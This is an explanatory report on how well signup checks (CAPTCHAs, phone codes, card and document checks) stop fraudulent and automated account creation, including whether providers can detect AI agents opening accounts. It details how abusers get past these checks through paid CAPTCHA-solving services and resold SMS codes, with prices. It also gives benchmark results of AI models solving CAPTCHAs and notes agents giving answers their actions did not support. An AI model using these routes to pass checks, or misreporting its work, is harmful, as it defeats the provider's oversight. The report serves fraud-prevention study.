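# How reliably signup identity checks stop fraudulent and automated account creation

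## What a signup check tests and how its reliability is measured

A signup check is any test that an online service makes before it grants a new account. Common checks require an applicant to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that is easy for people and supposed to be hard for software), enter a code sent by text message, enter a payment card, or photograph an identity document. Services rely on these checks because anyone with an internet connection can apply, and the service has almost no information about applicants when they sign up.

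When an applicant submits a name and an email address, a cloud provider (a company that rents computing, storage or hosting over the internet) must decide whether to give them access to its machines, often before receiving any payment. The applicant may be an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools towards a goal. One proposal would require cloud providers to refuse accounts that agents open for themselves, but a provider could comply only if its checks can distinguish those applicants from the rest.

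Fraudsters want accounts mainly to use in other schemes. An old use is sending spam, and *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes attackers who collect thousands of free webmail accounts for this purpose. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) found that fake Twitter accounts were used to expose real users to scams, phishing and malware. Criminals also open accounts with shops to collect welcome bonuses, reserve scarce products for resale, and test stolen cards on small purchases before attempting large ones, according to *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Help Net Security, 2026), which summarises a report by the internet company Akamai.

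Theft of computing is the use of fraudulent accounts that concerns a cloud provider most directly. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payment company Stripe, said that thieves make up one in six new customer signups at AI firms (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc*). They use or resell the free computing that comes with a trial, and some run up bills they never intend to pay.

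### Four things a check may establish

A signup check may establish that a person is present, that the applicant has used up a scarce resource, that the applicant can pay, or which legal person is responsible for the account. Services tend to call all of these checks "verification", but an applicant can pass any one and fail the others.

CAPTCHAs test whether a person is present, as do liveness checks, which test whether the face shown is a living person in front of the camera. An abuser's software might forward a CAPTCHA to a hired worker, who solves it and sends back the answer. A person was present, but the worker is not the applicant and will never use the account, so the provider has learned nothing about who will.

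Phone confirmation mostly tests whether a signup uses up a scarce resource, a phone number. Numbers usually cost something, and a service can limit how many accounts it allows per number. A correct code is no evidence that a person is present, because software can read a text message as easily as a person can. The check also depends on numbers being scarce, and free internet phone numbers have at times made it nearly worthless.

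A payment card check tests whether a user can pay, but it establishes little else. Criminals test stolen cards by opening new accounts, and the charge can go through without the cardholder knowing that the account exists. The check is also only partial evidence of ability to pay, since a card that covers a one-dollar test charge may not cover a month of heavy computing.

A document check is a remote inspection of an identity document, usually with a comparison to the applicant's face. It addresses the question of who is answerable for an account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law counts corporations as persons alongside human beings. A provider may therefore know exactly which company is answerable for an account while software does all the work and the company has no money in the bank.

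Adler and colleagues also propose the personhood credential, a tool designed to separate presence from identity. It is a digital token that a trusted body, such as a government, issues at most once to each person. Holders can show a website that they have the credential without revealing who they are. This would help a forum that wants one account per person, but would do little for a cloud provider that needs to know where to send a bill or a court summons.

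Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for other websites, makes a related distinction between automation and authenticity. In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Lee argues that when abuse mixes automated and human work, the core question is whether an account is authentic, whereas older tools looked only for automation. Detecting automation doesn't answer that question, since a person may be a fraudster and a program may be acting for an honest customer.

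### False acceptance and false refusal

Whichever of the four things it addresses, a check can let through a signup it should have stopped (a false acceptance) or turn away an honest customer (a false refusal). A provider can usually reduce one type of error by making the check stricter or laxer, but doing so increases the other, so it is hard to judge a check from a figure for only one of them.

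The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent signups that a check accepts, and the false refusal rate is the share of honest signups that it refuses. Because honest applicants normally far outnumber fraudulent ones, a check with a small false refusal rate can still refuse many honest people.

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 signups, of which 20,000 (2%) are fraudulent. Its check stops 90% of fraudulent signups and refuses 1% of honest applicants. It therefore stops 18,000 fraudulent signups, lets 2,000 through, and refuses 9,800 of the 980,000 honest applicants. About 35% of its 27,800 refusals fall on honest people, which a provider might think tolerable.

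Now let the fraudulent share be 0.1% and leave the check exactly as it was. It stops 900 of 1,000 fraudulent signups and refuses 9,990 of 999,000 honest applicants. About 92% of the people it refuses are honest. In general, if p is the fraudulent share of signups, d the share of fraud that the check stops and f the false refusal rate, the honest share of all refusals is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

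The table shows the same check applied to those two cases and to the two published figures for the fraudulent share: Akamai's 8.3% of account creation attempts in 2025 and Stripe's one in six at AI firms.

| Fraudulent share of 1,000,000 signups | Fraud stopped | Fraud let through | Honest applicants refused | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% (Stripe, AI firms) | 150,000 | 16,667 | 8,333 | 5% |
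| 8.3% (Akamai) | 74,700 | 8,300 | 9,170 | 11% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 92% |

Statisticians call neglecting p the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed it in software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The same limit appears in the 0.1% case above, where a check that caught every fraudster would reduce the honest share of refusals only from 92% to 91%. To reduce that share to half, the provider would have to cut the false refusal rate from 1% to about 0.09%, or roughly one honest applicant in 1,100. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* adds that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector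 useless.

Published fraud rates can be too high because a company that knows only which signups its check flagged may report the share it flagged as the share that was fraudulent. In the case where 2% of signups are fraudulent, the check flags 2.8%, a modest exaggeration. In the 0.1% case, it flags 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. Akamai's 8.3% is a share of attempts "linked to suspected fraud", so it may include some legitimate ones.

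A signal associated with fraud can also be common among honest users. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a study at Google by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, ranked phone carriers by how many abusive accounts came through them and calculated the share of each carrier's users who were good. That share was 41% for the most abused carrier, a supplier of internet phone numbers, but 98% for the third and fourth, both Indian mobile carriers. Blocking everyone on those two networks would have turned away about 49 good users for each bad one. Fraudsters also like virtual cards, which are card numbers that a bank or payment firm generates for temporary use. But these cards make up about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies, Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, said in Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*.

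Refusal counts don't include people who give up on the check and leave. Motoyama and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that even fairly simple CAPTCHAs drive away a substantial number of potential customers.

### Cost per account

The second measure of a check is cost per account, the total cost to an abuser of obtaining one working account. Motoyama and colleagues made the case for this measure with CAPTCHAs. Once businesses sell solved CAPTCHAs, somebody can always get past the puzzle, so a CAPTCHA should be judged by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what it protects. By the same reasoning, a signup check works when an account costs an abuser more than it earns.

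The measure connects to the false acceptance rate through simple division. If an attempt costs the abuser c and succeeds with probability s, a working account costs c/s on average. Say an attempt costs five cents. With no check, so does an account. A check that stops 90% of attempts raises the cost to fifty cents, because the abuser now needs ten tries for each success. An abuser who earns thirty cents from each account will quit. One who earns two dollars will carry on and complain about margins. The same check, with the same error rates, has defeated one of them and merely taxed the other. (The division assumes that every attempt has the same chance. In practice abusers learn which attempts succeed, and the cost drifts back down.)

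Outsiders can track the cost per account without seeing any provider's records, because sellers advertise their prices. A University of Cambridge index tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. In the Google study, the price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30–40% while abusers exploited free internet phone numbers, and it recovered after Google restricted those numbers. The researchers recommend watching prices as an early warning that a defence is failing.

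Price can also be misleading. In the Twitter study, the researchers worked with Twitter to disable 95% of the fraudulent accounts registered by the merchants they were following, then kept buying accounts. Prices did not rise appreciably, but 90% of the accounts they bought immediately afterwards were already suspended on arrival. A buyer therefore needed about ten accounts to get one that worked, which raised the cost per working account roughly tenfold. The merchants may have absorbed some of that increase, since they offered to replace dead accounts within 48 hours.

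The measure is best suited to bulk abuse. In Stripe's published conference session *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, a Stripe manager described one user who had created more than 86,000 accounts at an AI company without making a legitimate payment. A check that added one dollar to the cost of each account would have cost that user more than $86,000.

A check that adds one dollar to the cost of each account would add only one dollar for somebody who needs a single account. If that account is worth thousands, any price that honest customers would accept is too low to deter them. A lone applicant also doesn't produce the signals that reveal bulk operations. In the Google study, fewer than 30% of the phone numbers behind abusive accounts were unique, and abusers typically kept a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. Someone who signs up once, with a phone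 they have owned for years, shows neither pattern. These limits also apply to an AI agent that needs only one account. For such applicants, the false acceptance rate matters more than cost, as does whether the check ties the account to someone who can be held responsible.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on these rates and costs comes from purchases on the market for accounts, providers' logs, laboratory tests and vendors' claims, listed roughly from most to least trustworthy. The best studies combine purchases with logs.

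Purchased accounts are useful to researchers because they are known to be fraudulent and to have passed every check at signup. Each one is a confirmed false acceptance, which a provider's own records cannot single out. Thomas and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, matched them to Twitter's registration records, and used the patterns to build a classifier that found several million more. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) reports on 4,695 purchased accounts and a random sample of 300,000 accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. The researchers used the purchased accounts to check that the sample was representative.

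Buying accounts also has weaknesses as a way to measure reliability. Some sellers cheat. Eight of the Twitter merchants tried to pass off a total of 3,317 duplicates, and someone else later logged in to 10% of the accounts that the researchers had bought. In the months when they were active, the 27 merchants accounted for only 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, so most came from other sources. Buying accounts also can't measure how often checks turn away honest people, because rejected applications aren't for sale.

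Providers' logs cover every signup attempt but record only what the provider noticed. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports about 1.6 million blocked bot signup attempts per hour between April 2024 and April 2025. That is about 14 billion a year, more than the number of people alive, so the figure must include repeated attempts by the same programs. Microsoft does not report how many bots got through or how many people it blocked by mistake, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its figure. A provider could estimate its false refusals by admitting a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and watching what they do, though this would knowingly let in some fraud.

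Laboratory tests give clear error rates because the tester knows the right answers. Motoyama and colleagues ran a program built to defeat reCaptcha, a widely used CAPTCHA, on 100 puzzles from early 2008 and 100 from late 2009. The program solved 30% of the older puzzles and 18% of the newer ones, while people solved 75–90%. By the time the paper came out, reCaptcha had changed its puzzles and nobody had updated the program. Laboratory tests also leave out a live site's other defenses, such as the blocks some forums place on a network address after five to seven failures.

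Interviews with practitioners can show where fraud gets in, but not how often. In an interview-based report published by the British regulator Ofcom, the Integrity Institute traces some advertising fraud to the creation and verification of the advertiser's account.

Vendors' claims need the most care, because the company that reports the problem usually sells a product to fix it. Stripe sells a fraud detector called Radar. In early 2026 Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, wrote that the company's models had detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials in February than in November. In May, Sands told Roberts that such abuse had more than doubled in six months, and told Every that it had quadrupled in six months. Each figure may be right for the months it covers. But the number of abusive trials a model detects also rises when the model improves or the vendor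 signs more customers. All three figures also come from Stripe, so their agreement that abuse is rising is not independent confirmation.

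## CAPTCHAs and paid solving services

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Motoyama and colleagues repeat the usual definition, that a computer must be able to generate and mark the puzzle but can't easily solve it. A service that sets a CAPTCHA at signup infers from a correct answer that the applicant is a person. The inference fails if software can solve the puzzle, or if a hired worker solves it for the applicant. Since the late 2000s, businesses called solving services have sold solved CAPTCHAs to abusers in bulk, using people, software or both to solve them.

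### From distorted text to device tokens

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, which the character-recognition software of the time read badly. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, note that by 2014 automated tools read such text with more than 99% accuracy. Designers moved on to photographs, asking users to click every square with a traffic light, and then to small games, such as sliding a piece into a gap or turning an object the right way up. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, describe the sequence as an arms race in which each advance in machine vision and reasoning made the newest puzzle less effective.

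In 2013 Google began to score behaviour as well. A script on the page records how visitors move the mouse, how long they take and what browser they use, and the CAPTCHA company turns these signals into a risk score. Visitors who look safe may see only a box to tick, or nothing at all, while those whose score leaves some doubt get a puzzle. When Searles and colleagues ran Google's reCAPTCHA on its easier setting, 85% of participants got the tick box without any images.

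Some popular websites also kept using distorted-text CAPTCHAs years after software could solve them. Searles and colleagues tried to open accounts at the 200 most popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68, sliding puzzles on 14, and distorted text on 14.

When a visitor passes a CAPTCHA, the CAPTCHA company issues a token, a short piece of data that the website sends back to confirm the result. In *ThermoCAPTCHA*, Paul, Hossen and Hei (2026) propose tying this token to the visitor's device, which they say no existing CAPTCHA does.

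### Solving services and their prices

A solving service sells CAPTCHA solutions to customers, whose software forwards each puzzle as it comes up. The service also runs a job site, often under a different name, where workers solve the puzzles for a fraction of a cent each. Makers of bulk-signup software build a particular service into their product and take a share of the fees.

Motoyama and colleagues studied the CAPTCHA-solving trade from both sides. For about five months from September 2009, they paid eight services to solve puzzles from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, sending all eight the same puzzle every five minutes. They treated the most common answer as correct, and a hand check of about 1,000 puzzles found that this method had an 8% error rate. Seven of the eight services gave the right answer 86–89% of the time. The median response took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived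 within 20. The largest service solved at least 27 puzzles a second under load, which would be more than two million a day. The researchers estimated that it had 400 to 500 workers available at the time, possibly more.

Researchers signed up as workers at two sites that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Advertised pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. The hundred best earners at one site averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009, but $47 after the site cut its bonuses. In one puzzle, workers had to type the current time. Of the answers that gave a time, 78% matched China's time zone.

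At that time, solving services relied mainly on human workers rather than software. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of one kind of puzzle. Compared with workers who cost 50 cents per thousand solutions, the program would pay for itself only after 20 million correct solutions, and websites usually changed the puzzle long before then. The owner of one service had tried software and told them, "It is a big waste of time."

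Later prices come from scattered sources. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reports what one business charged customers and what it paid workers, though the pay figure is the one advertised on the job site. In their 2014 study of phone-verified accounts at Google, Thomas and colleagues priced human solving at 70 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs with over 95% accuracy, and software at $30 a month with 50% accuracy. Paul and colleagues cite a range of $1 to $4 per thousand from other publications, so it may be out of date.

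| Year | Customer pays per 1,000 | Worker receives per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | no figure | up to $10 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2010 | $1–$20, commonly $2 | $0.50–$1 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2012 | $0.70–$1 | $0.35–$1 | Boing Boing |
| 2014 | $0.70 | no figure | Thomas and colleagues |
| 2026 | $1–$4 | no figure | Paul and colleagues |

The price of paid solving has stayed within a few dollars per thousand CAPTCHAs through redesigns from distorted text to behavioural scoring. At $4 per thousand, a CAPTCHA adds less than half a cent to the cost of each account, even allowing for wrong answers. Stripe's user with 86,000 accounts could have paid about $350 to have a CAPTCHA solved for each.

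Thomas and colleagues examined 300,000 disabled Google accounts and found that 56% of the signups had involved a CAPTCHA. The abusers had solved these correctly 96% of the time, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of human solvers. The sample excludes anyone who gave up at the CAPTCHA, since they never got an account, but 96% is still higher than ordinary users' success rate on most CAPTCHAs.

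### Tying the answer to a device

If neither the answer nor the token records which device produced it, a website can't tell whether the applicant or a paid worker elsewhere solved the puzzle. Harder puzzles and better behavioural scoring don't help, because a real person solved the puzzle and moved the mouse. Paul and colleagues propose putting a session number and a device fingerprint (a summary of the device's characteristics) inside an encrypted token, so that the server can reject a token that arrives from a different session or device. If this works, abusers could no longer use solutions bought in bulk from strangers. Their own version uses a thermal camera to check for a live person, but ordinary laptops and phones don't have one, and they built the detector from only 286 images. Even a perfect version would show only that someone was briefly at the applicant's device.

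### Software against people

Searles and colleagues had 1,400 participants solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds that websites use, and compared the results with the best published software attacks.

| CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
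| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Sliding puzzle | 28–30 | no figure | 5.3 | 96% |

Software was more accurate than the participants wherever both figures exist, and about as fast or faster. The comparison is rough, though, because the participants faced live CAPTCHAs, while each software figure comes from a separate publication that attacked the version then in use. The accuracy for distorted text is the rate at which participants agreed with each other, and it rises from 65% to 85% overall if capitalization is ignored. The tick-box figure matches the share of participants to whom Google showed no images, so it probably reflects Google's confidence that they were human more than their skill. Still, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) later reported a similar result, with a bot passing Google's image challenges after about as many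 rounds as a person needed.

Each of those programs was built for a particular kind of puzzle, so a site could defeat it by changing the puzzle. A browser agent, an AI model that looks at a web page and then clicks and types, needs no rewriting when the puzzle changes. In May, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that across 20 puzzle types, people solved 93.3% and the best agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. In December, *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a platform for running agents, reported that 36% of CAPTCHA attempts failed, so nearly two thirds succeeded. The two papers used different puzzles, so these figures alone don't establish a trend.

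*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed and most recent test. In September 2026, it gave three commercial models and two human testers the same 4,000 puzzles, 200 of each of 20 types. The models saw only screenshots, had to click on exact points, and got one attempt at each puzzle. The table gives the percentage solved for ten of the types.

| Puzzle | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
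|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a button for a set time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Click the named animal | 98.5 | 90.5 | 100 | 98 |
| Add up dart scores | 43.5 | 82.5 | 94.5 | 98 |
| Swap cells to complete a bingo line | 20 | 93.5 | 48 | 100 |
| Click every matching photo in a grid | 64 | 62.5 | 39.5 | 65.5 |
| Click dots and shapes in order | 81.5 | 62 | 58 | 97.5 |
| Turn an object to match another | 22 | 70 | 40.5 | 100 |
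| Slide a piece into its gap | 13.5 | 40 | 16.5 | 99.5 |
| Mark the squares an object covers | 9 | 12.5 | 12 | 73.5 |
| Add up dice | 9 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 83 |
| Average of all 20 types | 49.4 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 94.1 |

On nine of the 20 types, at least one of the three models came within ten points of people. The familiar photo grid is one of the nine, partly because people scored only 65.5% on it. General agents fail the sliding puzzle most of the time, but specialist software solved it 96% of the time in the figures that Searles and colleagues collected. A site that wants to know whether software can pass its CAPTCHA has to consider both general agents and specialist software.

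These averages probably understate how well AI models can solve CAPTCHAs. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Google sells its Flash models as its faster, cheaper line. A much smaller model that Zhang and colleagues specialised for CAPTCHAs averaged 71.7% on the first attempt and solved about 86% of the puzzles within five. Success also depends on the tools around the model. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 80–90% of bingo puzzles when the agent also received information from the page's code, whereas the later GPT-5.4 solved 20% from screenshots alone.

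Passing a CAPTCHA is also easier on a test page than on a live one, where behavioural scoring may examine the visitor's mouse path. Zhang and colleagues hosted all the puzzles themselves, and their agents' clicks leave no such path. In *HLL* (2026), another test of agents on interactive CAPTCHAs, the agents sometimes gave a plausible final answer that their recorded actions didn't support. Checking how the visitor reached the answer would catch some of these cases. However, Paul and colleagues warn that models have begun to imitate human movements, and none of these studies measured how often an agent gets past a live behavioural score.

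Liu and colleagues tried to restore the gap between people and AI agents by designing 27 types of puzzle around things that agents do badly, such as following motion over several seconds or keeping a count in memory. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, while the best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, solved 5.9%. The difference is partly due to how the researchers chose the puzzles, since they kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot batch. The history of CAPTCHAs also gives little reason to expect such a gap to last.

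Even if it does last, the new puzzles may stop an agent working alone but do little to deter an abuser who can pay a solving service. The model's bill came to $3,122, and its scores by type suggest that it attempted the smaller set of 135 puzzles and solved eight, at about $390 per success. Gemini 3 Flash was far cheaper, at about 39 cents per success. A solving service can give the same puzzle to a person, who will almost certainly get it right. Workers would want more money for a puzzle that takes 31 seconds, but even at ten times the highest price in the 2026 range, the abuser would pay four cents.

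### What honest users pay

If the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 signups, 2% of them fraudulent, shows every applicant an image puzzle that takes 20 seconds, the 980,000 honest applicants spend about 5,400 hours on it in total. At $4 per thousand puzzles, it costs the fraudsters $80 to have a solving service complete the other 20,000.

Twenty seconds may be too low an estimate for solving a CAPTCHA during signup. Searles and colleagues asked half of the 1,000 participants in their main study to solve CAPTCHAs directly, and the other half to fill in account-creation forms that included them. The second group took 26.7% longer on average to solve the CAPTCHAs. The researchers acknowledge that the forms may have tired participants or divided their attention, but real applicants fill in forms too. Older people were slower on nearly every type of CAPTCHA, by about 0.09 seconds per year of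 age, or 3.6 seconds between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started a series of ten CAPTCHAs (30%) quit before finishing. Participants who also had to fill in account forms were 120% more likely to quit than those who had only the puzzles. All of them were paid workers earning small sums, so these results don't mean that a shop would lose 30% of its customers over a single CAPTCHA. They do give some support to older anecdotes about lost customers.

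If people solve 81% of image puzzles correctly, a site that allowed only one attempt would reject nearly one in five honest applicants. Sites therefore allow retries, which software can also use. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of more than 3,600 reCAPTCHA users over 13 months, concluded that websites should abandon reCAPTCHA and similar technology.

CAPTCHAs burden disabled people most. Blind users and many with poor sight can't complete image puzzles, and behavioural scoring may count against people whose motor impairments make them move a mouse unusually. The traditional alternative is a spoken CAPTCHA. Searles and colleagues cite an earlier study in which these took 28.4 seconds on average, against 9.8 for distorted text, and they found none on the 200 websites they visited. Paul and colleagues tested their thermal camera on 50 people, 20 of them visually impaired. The visually impaired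 participants did about as well with it as the sighted ones, and better than they did with reCAPTCHA. The trial was small and run by the product's designers, but it suggests that a website can check that a person is present without relying on their eyesight.

### What a CAPTCHA still does

A correct CAPTCHA answer now gives a service almost no information about who is applying. Thomas and colleagues measured a 96% success rate for abusive signups, and Searles and colleagues measured 81% for people solving image puzzles. At those rates, if 2% of applicants are fraudulent, about 2.4% of those who pass on the first attempt will be, so passing makes an applicant very slightly more likely to be fraudulent. The two figures come from different years and different puzzles, so the exact result is unreliable, but no plausible correction would make a pass good evidence of an honest applicant.

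CAPTCHAs are still useful against applicants who never produce an answer. A plain script can't solve a modern puzzle, and a small general model that anyone can download mostly can't either. The one that Zhang and colleagues started from averaged 11.4%. Anyone who wants accounts in bulk must therefore pay a solving service, pay for a stronger model or build a specialist one. Motoyama and colleagues similarly saw the CAPTCHA as a cheap source of friction that spares a site from using its more expensive defences on everybody. A cost of half a cent is enough to protect a comment box, but it won't deter someone who wants a free trial of cloud computing.

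Attempts to solve CAPTCHAs with software also leave traces. According to Motoyama and colleagues, a shift in a site's overall success rate over a few days is a strong sign that someone is using a software solver. The errors that Zhang and colleagues recorded could serve the same purpose. On a puzzle that asks the user to click anywhere except on a marked object, people were right every time and GPT-5.4 failed 77% of the time. A service could include such errors in a risk score, along with mouse movements and network address. Like other signals of bulk abuse, these are little help in detecting an agent that creates only one account.

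A CAPTCHA also can't distinguish abuse from ordinary delegation to an agent. When an agent on AgentBay gets stuck on a puzzle, the platform hands control to the user, who solves it in 15 to 20 seconds and lets the agent continue. The website receives the same correct answer it would if an abuser's software had sent the puzzle to a hired worker.

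## Phone verification and the market in phone numbers

In phone verification, the service texts a short code to the phone number an applicant enters, and the applicant copies the code into the signup form. The aim is to tie each account to a scarce phone number, which a carrier (a company that runs a phone network) usually charges for. Vonage, which sells phone verification to other businesses, claims that it "prevents bulk account creation and eradicates spam more effectively than captchas".

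Phone verification costs abusers more than a CAPTCHA. In the 2014 Google study, Thomas and colleagues found that accounts with a verified phone number cost 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without one. But abusers don't need to own a phone for each account, because SMS verification services sell the use of a number to receive a single code. The typical price in December 2025 was less than 30 US cents, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*.

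### What a correct code shows

A correct code shows that the applicant could read a message sent to that number at that moment. The applicant may not own the number, may lose access to it within the hour, and may not be the person whose name the carrier has on file. Google's *Verify your account* tells users that the check is "to confirm you're a real person". The page also advises anyone whose number Google rejects to use a number belonging to a friend or relative. This is sensible advice for an honest applicant, but the number on file may then belong to somebody who has never used the account.

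Google rejects numbers that have verified too many accounts. Because carriers reassign numbers that customers give up, a new subscriber can reach this limit without having opened an account.

The link between a number and a person is weakest on public SMS gateways, websites that lend out phone numbers for free and post the incoming messages where anyone can read them. Reaves, Scaife and colleagues, in *Sending Out an SMS*, examined nearly 400,000 such messages over 14 months and concluded that people mainly use the gateways to evade signup rules that require a verified number. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) tracked 17,141 of these numbers across 29 gateways for a year and collected more than 70 million messages, or about 4,000 per number. A service can easily block the numbers because the gateways list them publicly, but it will turn away some honest customers, since the 2023 paper also notes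 that some people use the numbers to protect their privacy.

### How free numbers undercut Google's check

Thomas and colleagues studied what happens when phone numbers become easy to get. They tracked advertised prices at 14 merchants over eight months and bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them. Prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. The accounts arrived in 24 to 48 hours and all worked at first, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month. At the lowest price and that average survival rate, each account that lasted a month cost the buyer about 27 cents. The actual cost was probably higher for the cheapest accounts, because the researchers found that price reflected quality.

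In the researchers' sample of 300,000 disabled accounts, 27% used American numbers, 22% Indian and 12% Indonesian. More than 1,000 carriers supplied the numbers, but ten of them covered half the accounts. Internet phone numbers, which work without a SIM card (the chip that connects a phone to a carrier's network), accounted for 24% of the sample.

Several American companies gave away internet phone numbers, and one required only a solved CAPTCHA. Google also allowed several accounts per number. Together, these policies let abusers obtain 25 verified accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. Human solvers charged 70 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, so the phone check added about three thousandths of a cent to the cost of an account. This method, which no longer works, accounted for 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

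Other abusive accounts used ordinary mobile numbers, many of them from India and Indonesia. Merchants could buy SIM cards in bulk for $140–420 per thousand. On some sites, people listed their own phone numbers and charged about 20 cents for each code they passed on. The Indian and Indonesian numbers came from the same places as many hired CAPTCHA solvers, and Iatskiv and colleagues, who report the same study, suspected that teams of people were receiving the codes by hand.

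In January 2014, Google blocked the numbers that anyone could get free by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other internet phone numbers it could recognise, and numbers on some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts, and only 12% used numbers from the most abused internet phone supplier, down from 80%. Merchants were running into the new limits, but they had also found internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before.

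The free numbers probably caused the 30–40% fall in market prices, since prices fell while the numbers were available and recovered once Google restricted them. One episode at one company can't prove this, and Iatskiv and colleagues report only a correlation between the abuse and the price drop. The new suppliers in April also show how quickly merchants adapt. The researchers concluded that a service needs to judge the reputation of phone numbers in finer detail than by carrier.

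Google's choice of a limit rather than a ban mattered to honest customers, who made up nearly all the users of the Indian carriers. A limit of one account per number turns away only people who apply after the first applicant with the same number. This hurts families who share a phone.

### What a code costs now

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) presented the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a price index covering 197 countries, in the *Science* article *Mapping the online manipulation economy*.

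According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. From the ten largest, they chose vendors that openly published both their prices and the number of codes they had in stock. They kept some others in reserve, including two they suspected of reselling. A script collects the price and stock for each combination of country and platform, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more stock. The index therefore measures asking prices, and a vendor with many unsold codes can pull the average down.

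The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country of the number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
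| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

At 26 cents a code, Stripe's user with 86,000 accounts would have paid about $22,000 for American numbers, compared with about $350 for solved CAPTCHAs. The index also covers Amazon Web Services, Google Firebase and OpenAI, so vendors sell codes for accounts at computing providers as well as on social media.

An account costs more than a code because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If both vendors charged 26 cents per code and gave no refunds for failures, an account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second.

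Anton Dek, the study's lead author, attributes much of this difference to the type of number. Companies that supply phone numbers to businesses sell virtual ones cheaply by the thousand, but these can often be traced to their issuer, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to tell apart from a normal customer's, so phone verification works best against the cheapest numbers.

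### Why prices differ between countries and platforms

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. Because both factors are present in both countries, the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes.

The high price of Japanese numbers also protects only services that require a Japanese number. An abuser can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about an American election. If a cloud provider accepts numbers from every country, an abuser need only pay the lowest price in the world, unless the provider treats some countries' numbers as riskier. A provider could require the number's country to match the customer's billing address, but that would turn away some travellers and people who have recently moved.

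A platform's defences seem to affect the price too. An American number costs about $3 for use on WhatsApp and 8 cents for use on X, according to Reuters. The price of SIM cards can't explain this gap, because both numbers are American. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, suggested that WhatsApp may vet its users more strictly, and described X as "quite lax" by comparison. WhatsApp told Reuters that it screens users with technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers. Demand may also explain part of the gap, since a WhatsApp account displays its phone number and somebody who wants to look American has to buy an American one.

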